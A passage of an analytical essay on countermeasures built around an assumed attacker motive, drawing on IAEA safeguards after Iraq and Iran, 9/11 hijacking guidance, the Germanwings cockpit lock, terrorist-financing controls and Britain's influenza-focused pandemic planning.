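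When the team gained access to the suspect buildings, Iraqi staff had already stripped them of equipment, burned records and scattered debris to cover their traces. Thorne says the team found no positive evidence of what the buildings had been for. The best clue was at another site, Tarmiya. Iraq said it was a transformer factory, but its electricity supply was far larger than such a factory would need. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project saw the team's photographs and recognised a plant for electromagnetic enrichment, which separates uranium isotopes with very large magnets. The second team chased the magnets from one military camp to another and photographed nearly a hundred lorries carrying the equipment out of a back gate.

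On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. By weight that is almost 40 significant quantities. Some of it came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's phosphate fertiliser plants.

Iraq's concealed work came closest to the inspectors at the IRT-5000 reactor, one of the four facilities they visited. Iraq irradiated material there and extracted about five grams of plutonium in three runs at a Tuwaitha laboratory, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of agency reports by the Federation of American Scientists. Five grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. The agency found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by any route. The programme was large and well funded but still some way from producing enough of its own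 material for a bomb.

Diversion was also a real danger. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq planned after invading Kuwait to take its declared highly enriched uranium once inspectors had made their routine visit in November 1990, and to have metal ready for a weapon by April 1991. Inspectors came twice a year, so they would not have returned until about May. War damage stopped the plan, and the IAEA states that Iraq diverted no safeguarded fuel. It is doubtful whether Iraqi engineers could have met the timetable, but inspectors would still have been wrong to abandon accounting for declared material to hunt for secret sites. They needed to check declared material more often as well as search for undeclared sites in a different way.

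### Would a better threat model have found the programme earlier?

Baute argues that Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had already held the powers they gained later. He adds that the IAEA would have learned more about Iraq's intentions from a fuller Iraqi declaration, the many open sources of the late 1980s and information from other states.

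This argument is convincing for Tuwaitha but less so for the programme as a whole. Iraq chose Tuwaitha under the old rules. If inspectors had been free to enter any building there, Iraq might have started the work somewhere else, as it did with the larger plants. Working without an established research centre would have been harder but not impossible. The speed of discovery in 1991 is also a poor guide to ordinary inspections. Inspectors had Security Council powers in a defeated country, and they still needed other governments' reconnaissance photographs to find the magnets.

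### How the agency repaired its safeguards

Environmental sampling allowed inspectors to detect past activity without finding the material itself. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles it picks up. Processing uranium leaves traces that can remain after the equipment is gone. The removal of equipment had frustrated the first team at Tuwaitha, and Baute credits sampling with helping to uncover Iraq's programme. The agency has since used the technique well beyond Iraq, and in 2019 it reported particles of processed natural uranium at an undeclared site. *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) identifies the site as a warehouse complex in Tehran. Sampling only works where inspectors have access, and they depend on others to tell them which buildings to sample.

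Outside intelligence helped the inspectors. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left, which turned out to be the magnets. A later tip led the sixth team to two buildings in central Baghdad full of papers on weapon design. Governments had to trust the agency with such material, so it restricted sensitive information to staff who needed it. According to a speaker in the PNNL interviews, much of the information later came because the agency had asked for it.

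Intelligence can also be wrong, and Baute warns that human sources can embellish or invent stories that nobody can verify. No inspectors were in Iraq from late 1998 to late 2002, and he recalls that people took every speculation about its weapons at face value. Inspectors then returned, and by March 2003 they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American-led survey after the invasion did not contradict them. Although the agency had needed intelligence to find Iraq's first programme, it also needed inspectors on the ground to test the claims about a second.

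In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, which turned these improvisations into a system. Until then inspectors had mostly checked that a state's declaration was correct, and the programme aimed to check that it was also complete. Officials separated the measures the agency could take under its existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority, so they could start on the first group without waiting for governments to negotiate the second.

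According to the IAEA, its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997. A state that accepts it must give the agency more access and more information, including reports on uranium mines and concentration plants. The 1972 agreement had exempted mining and ore processing from safeguards, so it was of little use against a country extracting uranium from fertiliser.

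In states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA now aims to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. If a state also has an additional protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of any of these, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency first drew this "broader conclusion", as it calls it, in 1999.

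The broader conclusion also lets the agency put less effort into the old threat, the diversion of declared material. The standard timeliness goals are based on the assumption that a state may already have a hidden plant ready to turn diverted material into weapon parts. If the agency is confident that no such plant exists, it can expect more time to react to a diversion and can reduce inspections at some declared facilities. But if it is wrong about secret sites, its protection against diversion is now weaker too.

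### Why the repair worked and where it stops

Photographs of the lorries and an Iraqi list of secret plants made the failure undeniable, and nobody could maintain that checking declarations was enough. Governments then backed the agency with intelligence, experts and a new legal instrument, and environmental sampling gave it a practical way to detect activity missing from the accounts. Sampling would have been useless without access rights, and it made the new rights more effective.

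The agency's adversary was also still a government that wanted a bomb, and only the method had changed. Much of the inspectors' experience carried over. Thorne notes that the nuclear teams, whose members had worked together before, got going faster than the UN's new teams for missiles and chemical weapons.

The protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a government with something to hide has a reason to stay out. By about 2021, 136 states had one in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. The agency's agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan cover only specified items, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports, so it does not attempt a conclusion about any of these countries as a whole.

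Special inspections have not filled the gap. After Iraq, the Board decided that they should take place "in rare occasions only", according to the Washington Institute. In 1993 the agency asked North Korea for one, based on suspicions that proved correct, but North Korea refused. The case went to the Security Council, and the country tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009.

### Iran in late 2026

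In Iran the agency has lost access to material it already knew about. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began a 12-day war that the United States later joined. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The standard timeliness goal for such material is one month. By mid-November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months.

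Inspectors returned in late 2025, but only to facilities that the attacks had not hit, according to TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The only inspection reported since then was from 12 to 15 September at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. That month, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance for the first time in 20 years.

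The agency said in its report of 13 November that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Safeguards were designed in 1972 to establish whether declared material had been diverted. The agency's threat model fully covers such diversion, and the agency has the instruments to check for it, but it cannot reach the material. Libnanews points out that missing verification is not evidence of diversion, and the agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

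A newer worry is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the war started. They have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Iran has told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat is lifted, a condition the agency has no power to meet.

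## Countermeasures that assume the attacker's motive

Some countermeasures, such as walls, work whatever the attacker wants, but many work only if the attacker has a particular aim. Designers can miss this dependence for years if every attacker they meet has that aim. Iraq changed how it tried to get a bomb but still wanted one, whereas the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used a familiar method, seizing airliners, for a purpose that American crews had no instructions for.

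### Hijackers who wanted to land

Before 2001, American crews learned to cooperate with hijackers, delay where they could, and get the aircraft on the ground, where negotiators would take over. AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem* reports that negotiation was the strategy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

The strategy made sense against a hijacker who wanted money, a flight to another country or the release of prisoners. He needed live hostages to bargain with, and he had to land to collect what he demanded. By landing instead of fighting him at 30,000 feet, the pilot avoided putting everyone at risk and gave the police time. In the late 1960s and early 1970s hijackers diverted dozens of American flights to Cuba, and most of the passengers came home unharmed.

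An example with invented numbers shows how much the advice depended on motive. Suppose an aircraft carries 150 people and its hijackers want either to bargain or to crash it into a building where 1,000 people would die. Suppose also that if the crew resists hijackers who mean to crash, everyone is saved half the time and the aircraft comes down in open country the other half.

| Average deaths (invented numbers) | Hijackers want to bargain | Hijackers mean to hit a building |
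|---|---|---|
| Crew complies | 2 | 1,150 |
| Crew resists | 20 | 75 |

If *q* is the chance that the hijackers mean to crash, complying leads to fewer expected deaths when 2(1 − *q*) + 1,150*q* is less than 20(1 − *q*) + 75*q*, which is true only while *q* is below 18/1,093, or about 1.6%. Compliance is therefore the better policy only if no more than about one hijacking in 61 is meant to end in a crash.

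Officials had some reason to put *q* near zero. According to AVweb, no US aircraft had been hijacked for 15 years, and an FAA spokeswoman said that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers before the attacks. But the commission that investigated the attacks found that aviation officials had considered suicide hijackings as early as 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored* reports. The officials discounted them and concentrated on explosives and other concerns. A press account of the commission's work, reproduced on the blog This Modern World, describes a spring 2001 FAA warning to airports that distinguished hijackers who want to exchange hostages for prisoners from those who want to die in a spectacular explosion. The warning suggested that the second kind would probably prefer a domestic flight. The FAA had therefore put the relevant distinction in writing, but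 its advice to crews still covered only the first kind of hijacker.

On 11 September the hijackers flew the aircraft themselves. The crews could not choose to land, and the hijackers had nothing to negotiate. It is less clear how many deaths the guidance caused. The hijackers attacked quickly with knives, and crews trained to resist might also have failed to stop them. The best evidence that resistance could help comes from the fourth aircraft, Flight 93, where passengers learned by telephone that other planes had hit buildings. They fought back about half an hour after the hijacking began, and the aircraft crashed in a Pennsylvania field. The commission thought it would otherwise have reached the White House or the Capitol.

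The FAA could easily have improved its guidance by keeping the advice to comply with hijackers and adding signs that it no longer applied, such as a hijacker who wants to take the controls.

### How the cockpit door locks

After the attacks, the FAA set standards in 2002 that required operators of more than 6,000 aircraft to install reinforced doors between passengers and pilots, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2015). International rules now call for a door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock and unlock while seated.

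The door also has to let crew members in, including when the pilots are unconscious. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French air accident investigators on the Germanwings crash, describes how the lock on that Airbus A320 worked:

1. Someone in the cabin enters the normal code on a keypad. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for one second, and the pilots can see the person on a screen.
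2. A pilot can hold a switch at UNLOCK to open the door or move it to LOCK to refuse. LOCK also disables the keypad for five minutes. If nobody touches the switch, the door stays locked.
3. If the crew think the pilots are incapacitated, they enter an emergency code. The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds and the door then unlocks for five seconds, unless somebody in the cockpit has moved the switch to LOCK.

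The LOCK setting on an Airbus cockpit door overrides the emergency code in case a hijacker has learned it, as a former accident investigator explains in Popular Science's *How An Airbus Cockpit Locking Mechanism Works*. After the Germanwings crash, Euronews (2015) reported a related worry that attackers could pressure cabin crew into revealing codes.

| Who enters the emergency code | Who is in the cockpit | Switch | Result |
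|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | Unconscious pilot | Untouched | Door opens, as intended |
| Hijacker with a stolen code | Pilot defending the aircraft | LOCK | Door stays shut, as intended |
| Captain | Co-pilot who means to crash | LOCK | Door stays shut and the captain cannot intervene |

In the last two cases the lock receives the same code and the same switch setting, so it must respond in the same way. The designers had allowed for an incapacitated pilot, but they assumed that any pilot able to move the switch would use it to protect the aircraft.

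### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit at about 10:30 local time, shortly after the aircraft reached its cruising height of 38,000 feet. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed behind him, the co-pilot reset the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest available, and the aircraft began to descend.

 

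A little over four minutes after the captain left, the buzzer sounded once, for one second. Somebody in the cabin then called the cockpit four times on the interphone, knocked, asked for the door to be opened and finally struck it violently. The co-pilot did not respond to them or to the air traffic controllers. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps six and a half minutes after the buzzer, and everyone on board died.

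The lock made it easy for the co-pilot to keep the keypad disabled until the impact. If he responded to the buzzer by moving the switch to LOCK, he needed to do so only once more.

BEA found that the case for reinforced doors rested on the assumption that the threat came from outside the cockpit. Regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside, either at first or when they later refined the rules. The investigators wrote that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

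Earlier crashes had given some warning. The investigators listed 12 accidents and incidents since 1980 in which a crew member had acted deliberately, might have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected the flight. The closest match was a LAM Mozambique Airlines crash that killed 33 people 16 months before Germanwings. The captain was alone in the cockpit, somebody selected altitudes that took the aircraft into the ground, and the voice recorder picked up repeated knocking.

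A weaker door would have given the Germanwings captain only a chance of saving the plane. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, before cockpit doors were reinforced, the captain got back to his seat and tried to pull the nose up while the relief co-pilot kept pushing it down. All 217 people on board died. In two other crashes on the list, one pilot could not overcome the other even though both were in the cockpit throughout.

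Medical rules for pilots made a similar assumption. Under the "1% rule", regulators accept a small risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, for example by a heart attack, because a second pilot can take over. This reasoning fails when a pilot deliberately crashes the aircraft, so BEA suggested a target a hundred times stricter for mental disorders that could lead to such an act, though it admitted that regulators might struggle to meet it. The rules also relied on pilots to report their own illness, even when the illness affected their judgement and reporting it could end their careers.

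BEA considered several ways to let a locked-out pilot back in, including fingerprint readers and a key the pilot would carry. It recommended none of them, because each would weaken security or add cost and it judged hijacking the greater danger. This choice was defensible, since a key that overrides the lock would give a hijacker a reason to seize the pilot when he left the cockpit.

### The two-person rule

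Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. A flight attendant would usually step in when one pilot left. Many airlines elsewhere already did this, but Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, did not require it. FlightGlobal reported that an EASA task force saw no need to change the locks because it thought the second person would reduce the risk.

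A flight attendant in the cockpit can open the door, and having another person there might interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought. But a flight attendant is unlikely to win a struggle for the controls. BEA concluded that requiring a second person in the cockpit would make suicide harder without ruling it out.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measure was not based on a thorough threat and risk assessment. Letting another person into the cockpit could give an attacker a new opening, which was the danger the door was there to prevent. However, the task force knew of no incident caused by a cabin crew member in the cockpit.

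EASA then surveyed the industry. Its *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) covers 3,784 responses, 86% from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, the agency also analysed a weighted group of 268 that included airlines, national authorities and trade associations. Of these, 165 did not consider the recommended measures effective and appropriate, 81 did and 22 had no opinion. The survey recorded opinions rather than incidents, and EASA warned that the answers might not represent the sector. In July 2016 it nevertheless relaxed its advice and left each airline to assess the risks and decide for itself.

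The rule came back in response to a different danger, pilots losing consciousness. On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot fainted while alone in the cockpit of an aircraft carrying 205 people. *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* (Stambaugh, 2025) reports that the aircraft flew on autopilot for ten minutes with nobody in control. The captain tried the normal entry procedure several times, then entered the emergency code. The co-pilot managed to open the door before the timer ran out, according to *Single Pilot Operations?* by Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI).

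In May 2026, ten years after relaxing its recommendation, EASA reinstated it. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites this incident and Germanwings, along with experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory. EASA first recommended a second person because of a pilot who meant to kill. It reinstated the advice mainly because a pilot might become incapacitated while alone in the cockpit, and its stated aim is to prevent a loss of control when that happens. The second person can open the door in either case. The recommendation is still not binding, and national authorities may accept another arrangement that is equally safe.

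### What money-laundering controls look for

Banks face a similar problem with customers' motives. Money laundering starts with a crime that has already made money. A drug dealer with a lot of cash has to get it into a bank, hide where it came from and make it look like ordinary income. Banks therefore look for large cash deposits, unexplained wealth and transfers with no apparent business purpose. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and must report potentially criminal activity within 30 days of a suspicious transaction.

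Someone who finances an attack can start with lawful money, such as wages or a donation. The crime comes later, so he has no dirty money to clean, and the attack may require very little money. A bank that checks whether a customer's funds have a lawful source may find that they do.

*Monograph on terrorist financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, 2004), a 9/11 Commission staff report, estimates that the September 11 plot cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. Most of it arrived by wire transfer or as cash and traveller's cheques from abroad. The $300,000 averages about $16,000 for each of the 19 hijackers, an amount that could pass for living costs and flying lessons.

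The $10,000 rule did not detect the hijackers' smaller wire transfers and cash withdrawals, as the trade publication AML Intelligence notes. A lower threshold would have flagged more of these transactions, but also many by harmless customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a million customers a year received similar sums from abroad. An alarm that flagged all of them, including all 19 hijackers, would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

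A declassified intelligence assessment, published by The Black Vault, concluded that the plotters' dealings could not have alerted officials or banks without some other reason for suspicion. Intelligence agencies had an interest in that conclusion, but the 9/11 Commission's staff reached a similar one about fund-raising. A charity can send millions of dollars to its own overseas office, where the money can then be diverted to terrorists. The staff wrote that a competent operation of this kind "will not be apparent to bank personnel".

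Even with the right threat model, banks would therefore have done little better with the same information. A bank clerk needed someone else to supply a name, whereas pilots could have acted on a revised instruction.

### The extension of October 2001

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its work to terrorist financing in October 2001 and issued eight special recommendations. It asked governments to make terrorist financing a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and require banks to report transactions they suspected were linked to terrorism. Other recommendations covered charities, informal money-transfer services and the information included with wire transfers.

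Some of these measures depend less than others on recognising a pattern. A bank can freeze the account of a person on a sanctions list without judging what his transactions mean, but somebody must first put him on the list. The United States had already imposed sanctions on Osama bin Laden after the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa. A lack of intelligence and an unwillingness to use classified data initially held back the asset freezes, according to *An Account On Al-Qaeda's 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Financing*. The duty to report suspicious transactions has a more basic weakness, because bank staff must recognise activity that may look entirely normal.

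Later evidence does not show that this weakness has gone away. AML Intelligence considers modern monitoring much better at matching transactions to known patterns of terrorist financing, but it gives no detection rate and says that terrorists' transactions still often look like day-to-day spending. Attacks that failed for lack of money are also hard to count, because plots abandoned early may never come to light. Controls may also have made al-Qaeda's fund-raising slower or riskier without producing many arrests, a benefit that would not appear in a count of useful bank reports. Gorton (2004), a member of the 9/11 Commission, testified that financial measures were simply one of many tools against al-Qaeda, a more modest view than the hope that banks would spot the next plot.

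### What the door and the records achieved

The cockpit door has worked against the threat it was built for. Nobody has repeated the September 11 method against an American airliner, although tighter screening and passengers who now expect to fight deserve some of the credit. The lock also helped protect an aircraft from one of its own pilots in 2012, when a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight and left the cockpit. An off-duty captain took his place beside the first officer. The incoherent captain tried to enter his code to get back in, but passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas.

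Financial records have been most useful after attacks. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* reconstructs how the hijackers received their money and returned about $26,000 to an al-Qaeda facilitator just before the flights. According to Time, the same investigation reported that a man had given one hijacker $1,900 in traveller's cheques and never disclosed it, though the FBI had questioned him extensively. Such records can reveal a plotter's associates even if nobody found the payments odd at the time. They are less useful once money crosses borders, which the commission's staff found made cases harder to prove.

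### Testing a countermeasure against other motives

These cases suggest that before relying on a countermeasure, designers should work out what it does if the people it affects want something unexpected or are unable to want anything. For a cockpit lock, they should consider a hostile, a loyal and an unconscious person on each side of the door. For a bank alarm, they should consider a customer who plans violence with legally obtained money, and for an AI safeguard designed to detect malicious users, a case with no such user.

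EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study that outside consultants completed in 2025, sets out a method for aviation safety experts to identify and rate the harm that a security measure might do. The method is meant for measures still under consideration, but the consultants applied it to existing ones. More than 20 years after reinforced cockpit doors became standard, the consultants found that the doors had repeatedly played a part when a crew member locked others out.

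A countermeasure that fails such a test may still be worth having. BEA had good reasons to keep the door. The test shows where a second measure is needed, preferably one that works against several motives, such as having another person who can open the door. The test also requires estimating how likely the other motive is and how much harm it could do. The FAA had thought of suicide hijackers by 1998, but it discounted the possibility and left its advice to crews unchanged.

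## Britain's influenza plans and the Covid-19 pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Since 2005 its risk assessments had ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency it faced, and officials had a strategy, stockpiles and a long record of exercises. Covid-19 reached Britain in January 2020, and the government soon abandoned the strategy. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, found in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She also found it ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, so the focus on influenza can't fully explain why it was unprepared for Covid-19.

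### Two scenarios with nothing between them

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the national risk assessments, and the health department designed the disease scenarios. Officials represented each group of risks with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of the event, and they wrote two for infectious disease.

| Edition | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging infectious disease |
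|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |

The influenza scenario in the 2019 edition has 4,100 times as many deaths as the other scenario. Official figures show that Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, despite lockdowns. Planners had no scenario in which a disease other than influenza killed nearly that many people.

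The smaller scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003, killed about one in ten known patients and then died out. The department's expert committee had called such an outbreak likely, but warned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. Officials still based the scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett calls a significant error because it implied that a new disease other than influenza would stay small.

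Concentrating on influenza was reasonable. A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary, Matt Hancock, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years, and Hallett accepts that influenza remains the biggest predictable disease risk. But low probability cannot explain why officials left out a coronavirus pandemic. In 2014 and 2016 they dropped a risk only if its chance over five years was below 1 in 20,000. Even an event expected once in 1,000 years has about a 1 in 200 chance over five years, which is a hundred times the cut-off. Two coronaviruses had also caused deadly outbreaks since 2002.

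Katharine Hammond told the inquiry that the secretariat she ran lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. That is a fair reason not to write dozens of them, but a weaker one for having only two that differ so much in scale.

### How the strategy came to accept infection

The influenza scenario showed what might happen if nobody did anything to slow the virus, because the effect of countermeasures would depend on the virus. This is a sensible way to measure a threat. The mistake came in the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* of 2011, which treated much of that harm as unavoidable. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

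1. Half the population would have symptoms, and 2.5% of those people would die if there was no effective treatment. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that is 67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.
2. It would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK. Local measures would have little effect nationally, and planners could not rely on them to buy time.
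3. The government would therefore encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives, give advice on hygiene and staying at home, and keep legal compulsion as a last resort.
4. Services would have to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

In the strategy, officials also expected antiviral medicines and vaccination to affect how badly a pandemic hit the country. Neither was available for a new coronavirus, and influenza antivirals such as oseltamivir do not work against coronaviruses. Officials described the strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but it did not adequately explain how to stop a disease spreading without medicines.

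The second step was better justified for influenza than for SARS. Many people infected with influenza have no symptoms, so tracing everyone they have met is difficult. Infection without symptoms was not widespread with SARS, and basic measures such as tracing and quarantine controlled it. Covid-19, like SARS, was caused by a coronavirus, but infection without symptoms was widespread, as with influenza. A plan designed for SARS would therefore also have had faults.

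In the smaller scenario, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, so they planned to trace contacts for a disease with 2,000 cases but not for one that could infect millions. Even the plan for the smaller outbreak may not have existed. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

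Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" of accepting the spread was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an interest in saying so, since he had been health secretary for 18 months when Covid-19 arrived and had left the strategy in place. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when everything else fails. Still, Hancock's distinction is useful. Planners who wanted to stop influenza might have built laboratories and tracing teams that could also be used against a coronavirus. A coronavirus plan that accepted mass infection would have left Britain just as short of both.

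### What the exercises tested

Between 2003 and 2018 the four UK governments and their agencies ran many exercises. Several dealt with coronaviruses or other dangerous diseases, and their findings anticipated much of what went wrong in 2020.

| Exercise | Disease | Main findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, June 2003, England and Wales | SARS | Need for contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare NHS capacity and a care homes strategy | The same subjects came up in later exercises |
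| Goliath, December 2003, Northern Ireland | SARS | Need for more discussion of preventing the initial spread | The 2011 strategy assumed that spread was unavoidable |
| Surge exercise, March 2015, England | Ebola | Special centres could take one patient, but several would be a serious challenge | A specialist programme, with eight beds for airborne diseases |
| Alice, February 2016, England | MERS | Need for a test that laboratories could scale up, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation | Nobody took charge of the actions, and several stayed unfinished |
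| Cygnus, October 2016, UK-wide | Influenza | Plans and capacity not sufficient for a severe pandemic | 14 of the 22 lessons incomplete in June 2020 |

Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed 12 actions, including writing a briefing paper on the South Korean experience. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper. It would have cost almost nothing, so a lack of money does not explain the omission.

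Exercise Cygnus was much bigger, with more than 950 participants over three days. But its scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population, when it was too late to stop the virus. Participants practised managing the consequences and found that the country could not cope. They doubted that social care could support all the patients hospitals planned to discharge. According to the *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), the national plan was spread across the 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents.

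In February 2017 ministers agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and more radical ways of slowing transmission. Officials left both out of their work plan two months later, and the ministerial committee never met again. The board in charge of the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Brexit explains only part of the delay, because the work had been due by early 2018 and Hammond had reported a lack of resources in August 2017. The no-deal preparations also brought some benefits, including extra staff and larger stocks of medicines. Officials did finish some of the pandemic work, including a draft emergency bill and some planning for excess deaths.

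An exercise can test whether a plan works in the scenario its designers choose, but it rarely shows that they chose the wrong one. In 2016 officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak small enough to contain and an influenza pandemic too advanced to stop. According to Hallett, nobody at the health department or Public Health England compared the two and asked how to stop a new disease that could become a pandemic. No exercise in any of the UK's four nations covered an emerging disease on a pandemic scale, so nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

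Influenza exercises could produce advice that was useful against other diseases. *Seven reports*, by Cygnus Reports, a group that campaigned for disclosure of the findings, describes Exercise Pica, held about a year before Covid-19 to test how family doctors' services would cope with an influenza pandemic. Participants recommended remote consultations, which keep infectious patients out of waiting rooms whatever virus they carry.

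### Places that had already met SARS or MERS

Britain had only one confirmed SARS case, and the patient survived. South Korea had a much worse experience with MERS in 2015, and afterwards it built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could increase testing quickly. It detected Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and soon began isolating people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, could identify people exposed to the new virus within days and quarantine them. It also restricted international travel early, so the effects of its testing are hard to separate from those of the travel restrictions.

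These cases support the view that a government can learn from a recent outbreak to expect the right kind of threat, but some countries prepared better than Britain without that lesson. The inquiry's report on testing and tracing, published on 19 November 2026, names Singapore, Australia and Germany as better prepared, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. All three had markedly lower death rates than the UK in the first six months. Singapore had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, but Australia and Germany had only a handful of cases. Death rates also depend on age, geography and when the virus arrived, so the comparison cannot show how many British deaths better plans would have prevented.

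### The wrong disease or too little capacity?

Planning for the wrong disease was only part of Britain's problem. Exercise Cygnus showed in 2016 that the country was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic either. The health service was already full every winter, and social care was short of staff. These weaknesses would have hurt the country in either pandemic, while others came directly from the decision to plan for influenza.

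| What Britain lacked in January 2020 | Would it have mattered under the influenza plan? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity in hospitals and social care | Yes, as Cygnus showed | Weak capacity |
| Reliable distribution and fitting of protective equipment | Yes, as influenza exercises had shown | Weak capacity |
| Mass testing and contact tracing | Little, because the plan did not rely on them | Small coronavirus scenario and acceptance of spread |
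| Mass quarantine and border controls | Little, for the same reason | The same, with unfinished work after Alice |
| A plan for lockdown and its economic costs | Little, because the plan relied on voluntary advice | Failure to plan for drastic measures against any disease |

Britain's experience with testing shows how planning for the wrong threat can leave a country with too little capacity. British scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, yet there was no widespread testing for several months. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that the agency had never planned mass testing and expected to test only for surveillance and research. Officials gave up community testing and tracing in March 2020 because they lacked equipment, tests and the means to process them. According to LBC, the inquiry found that this made later lockdowns more likely.

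More laboratories alone would not have been enough. Suppose, for illustration, that tracers can handle 100 new cases a day and cases double every three days. If tracing does not slow the spread, ten times that capacity would last only about ten days longer. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, tracing, isolation and other measures must together prevent more than two-thirds of those infections for case numbers to fall. Large tracing systems are therefore most valuable early, alongside quarantine and border checks that keep case numbers low enough to trace. Officials who believed that such measures could not delay the epidemic had little reason to prepare them.

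If planners had prepared for a pandemic-scale coronavirus with the same budget, they could probably have afforded the cheaper measures, such as agreements with private laboratories, a quarantine plan and a study of South Korea. Thousands of spare hospital beds would have required new money. Even the cheaper measures might not have been carried out, because officials rehearsed the right family of viruses in Exercise Alice and still did not act on the recommendations. After Exercise Cygnus, they similarly neglected preparations for influenza, the disease they took most seriously.

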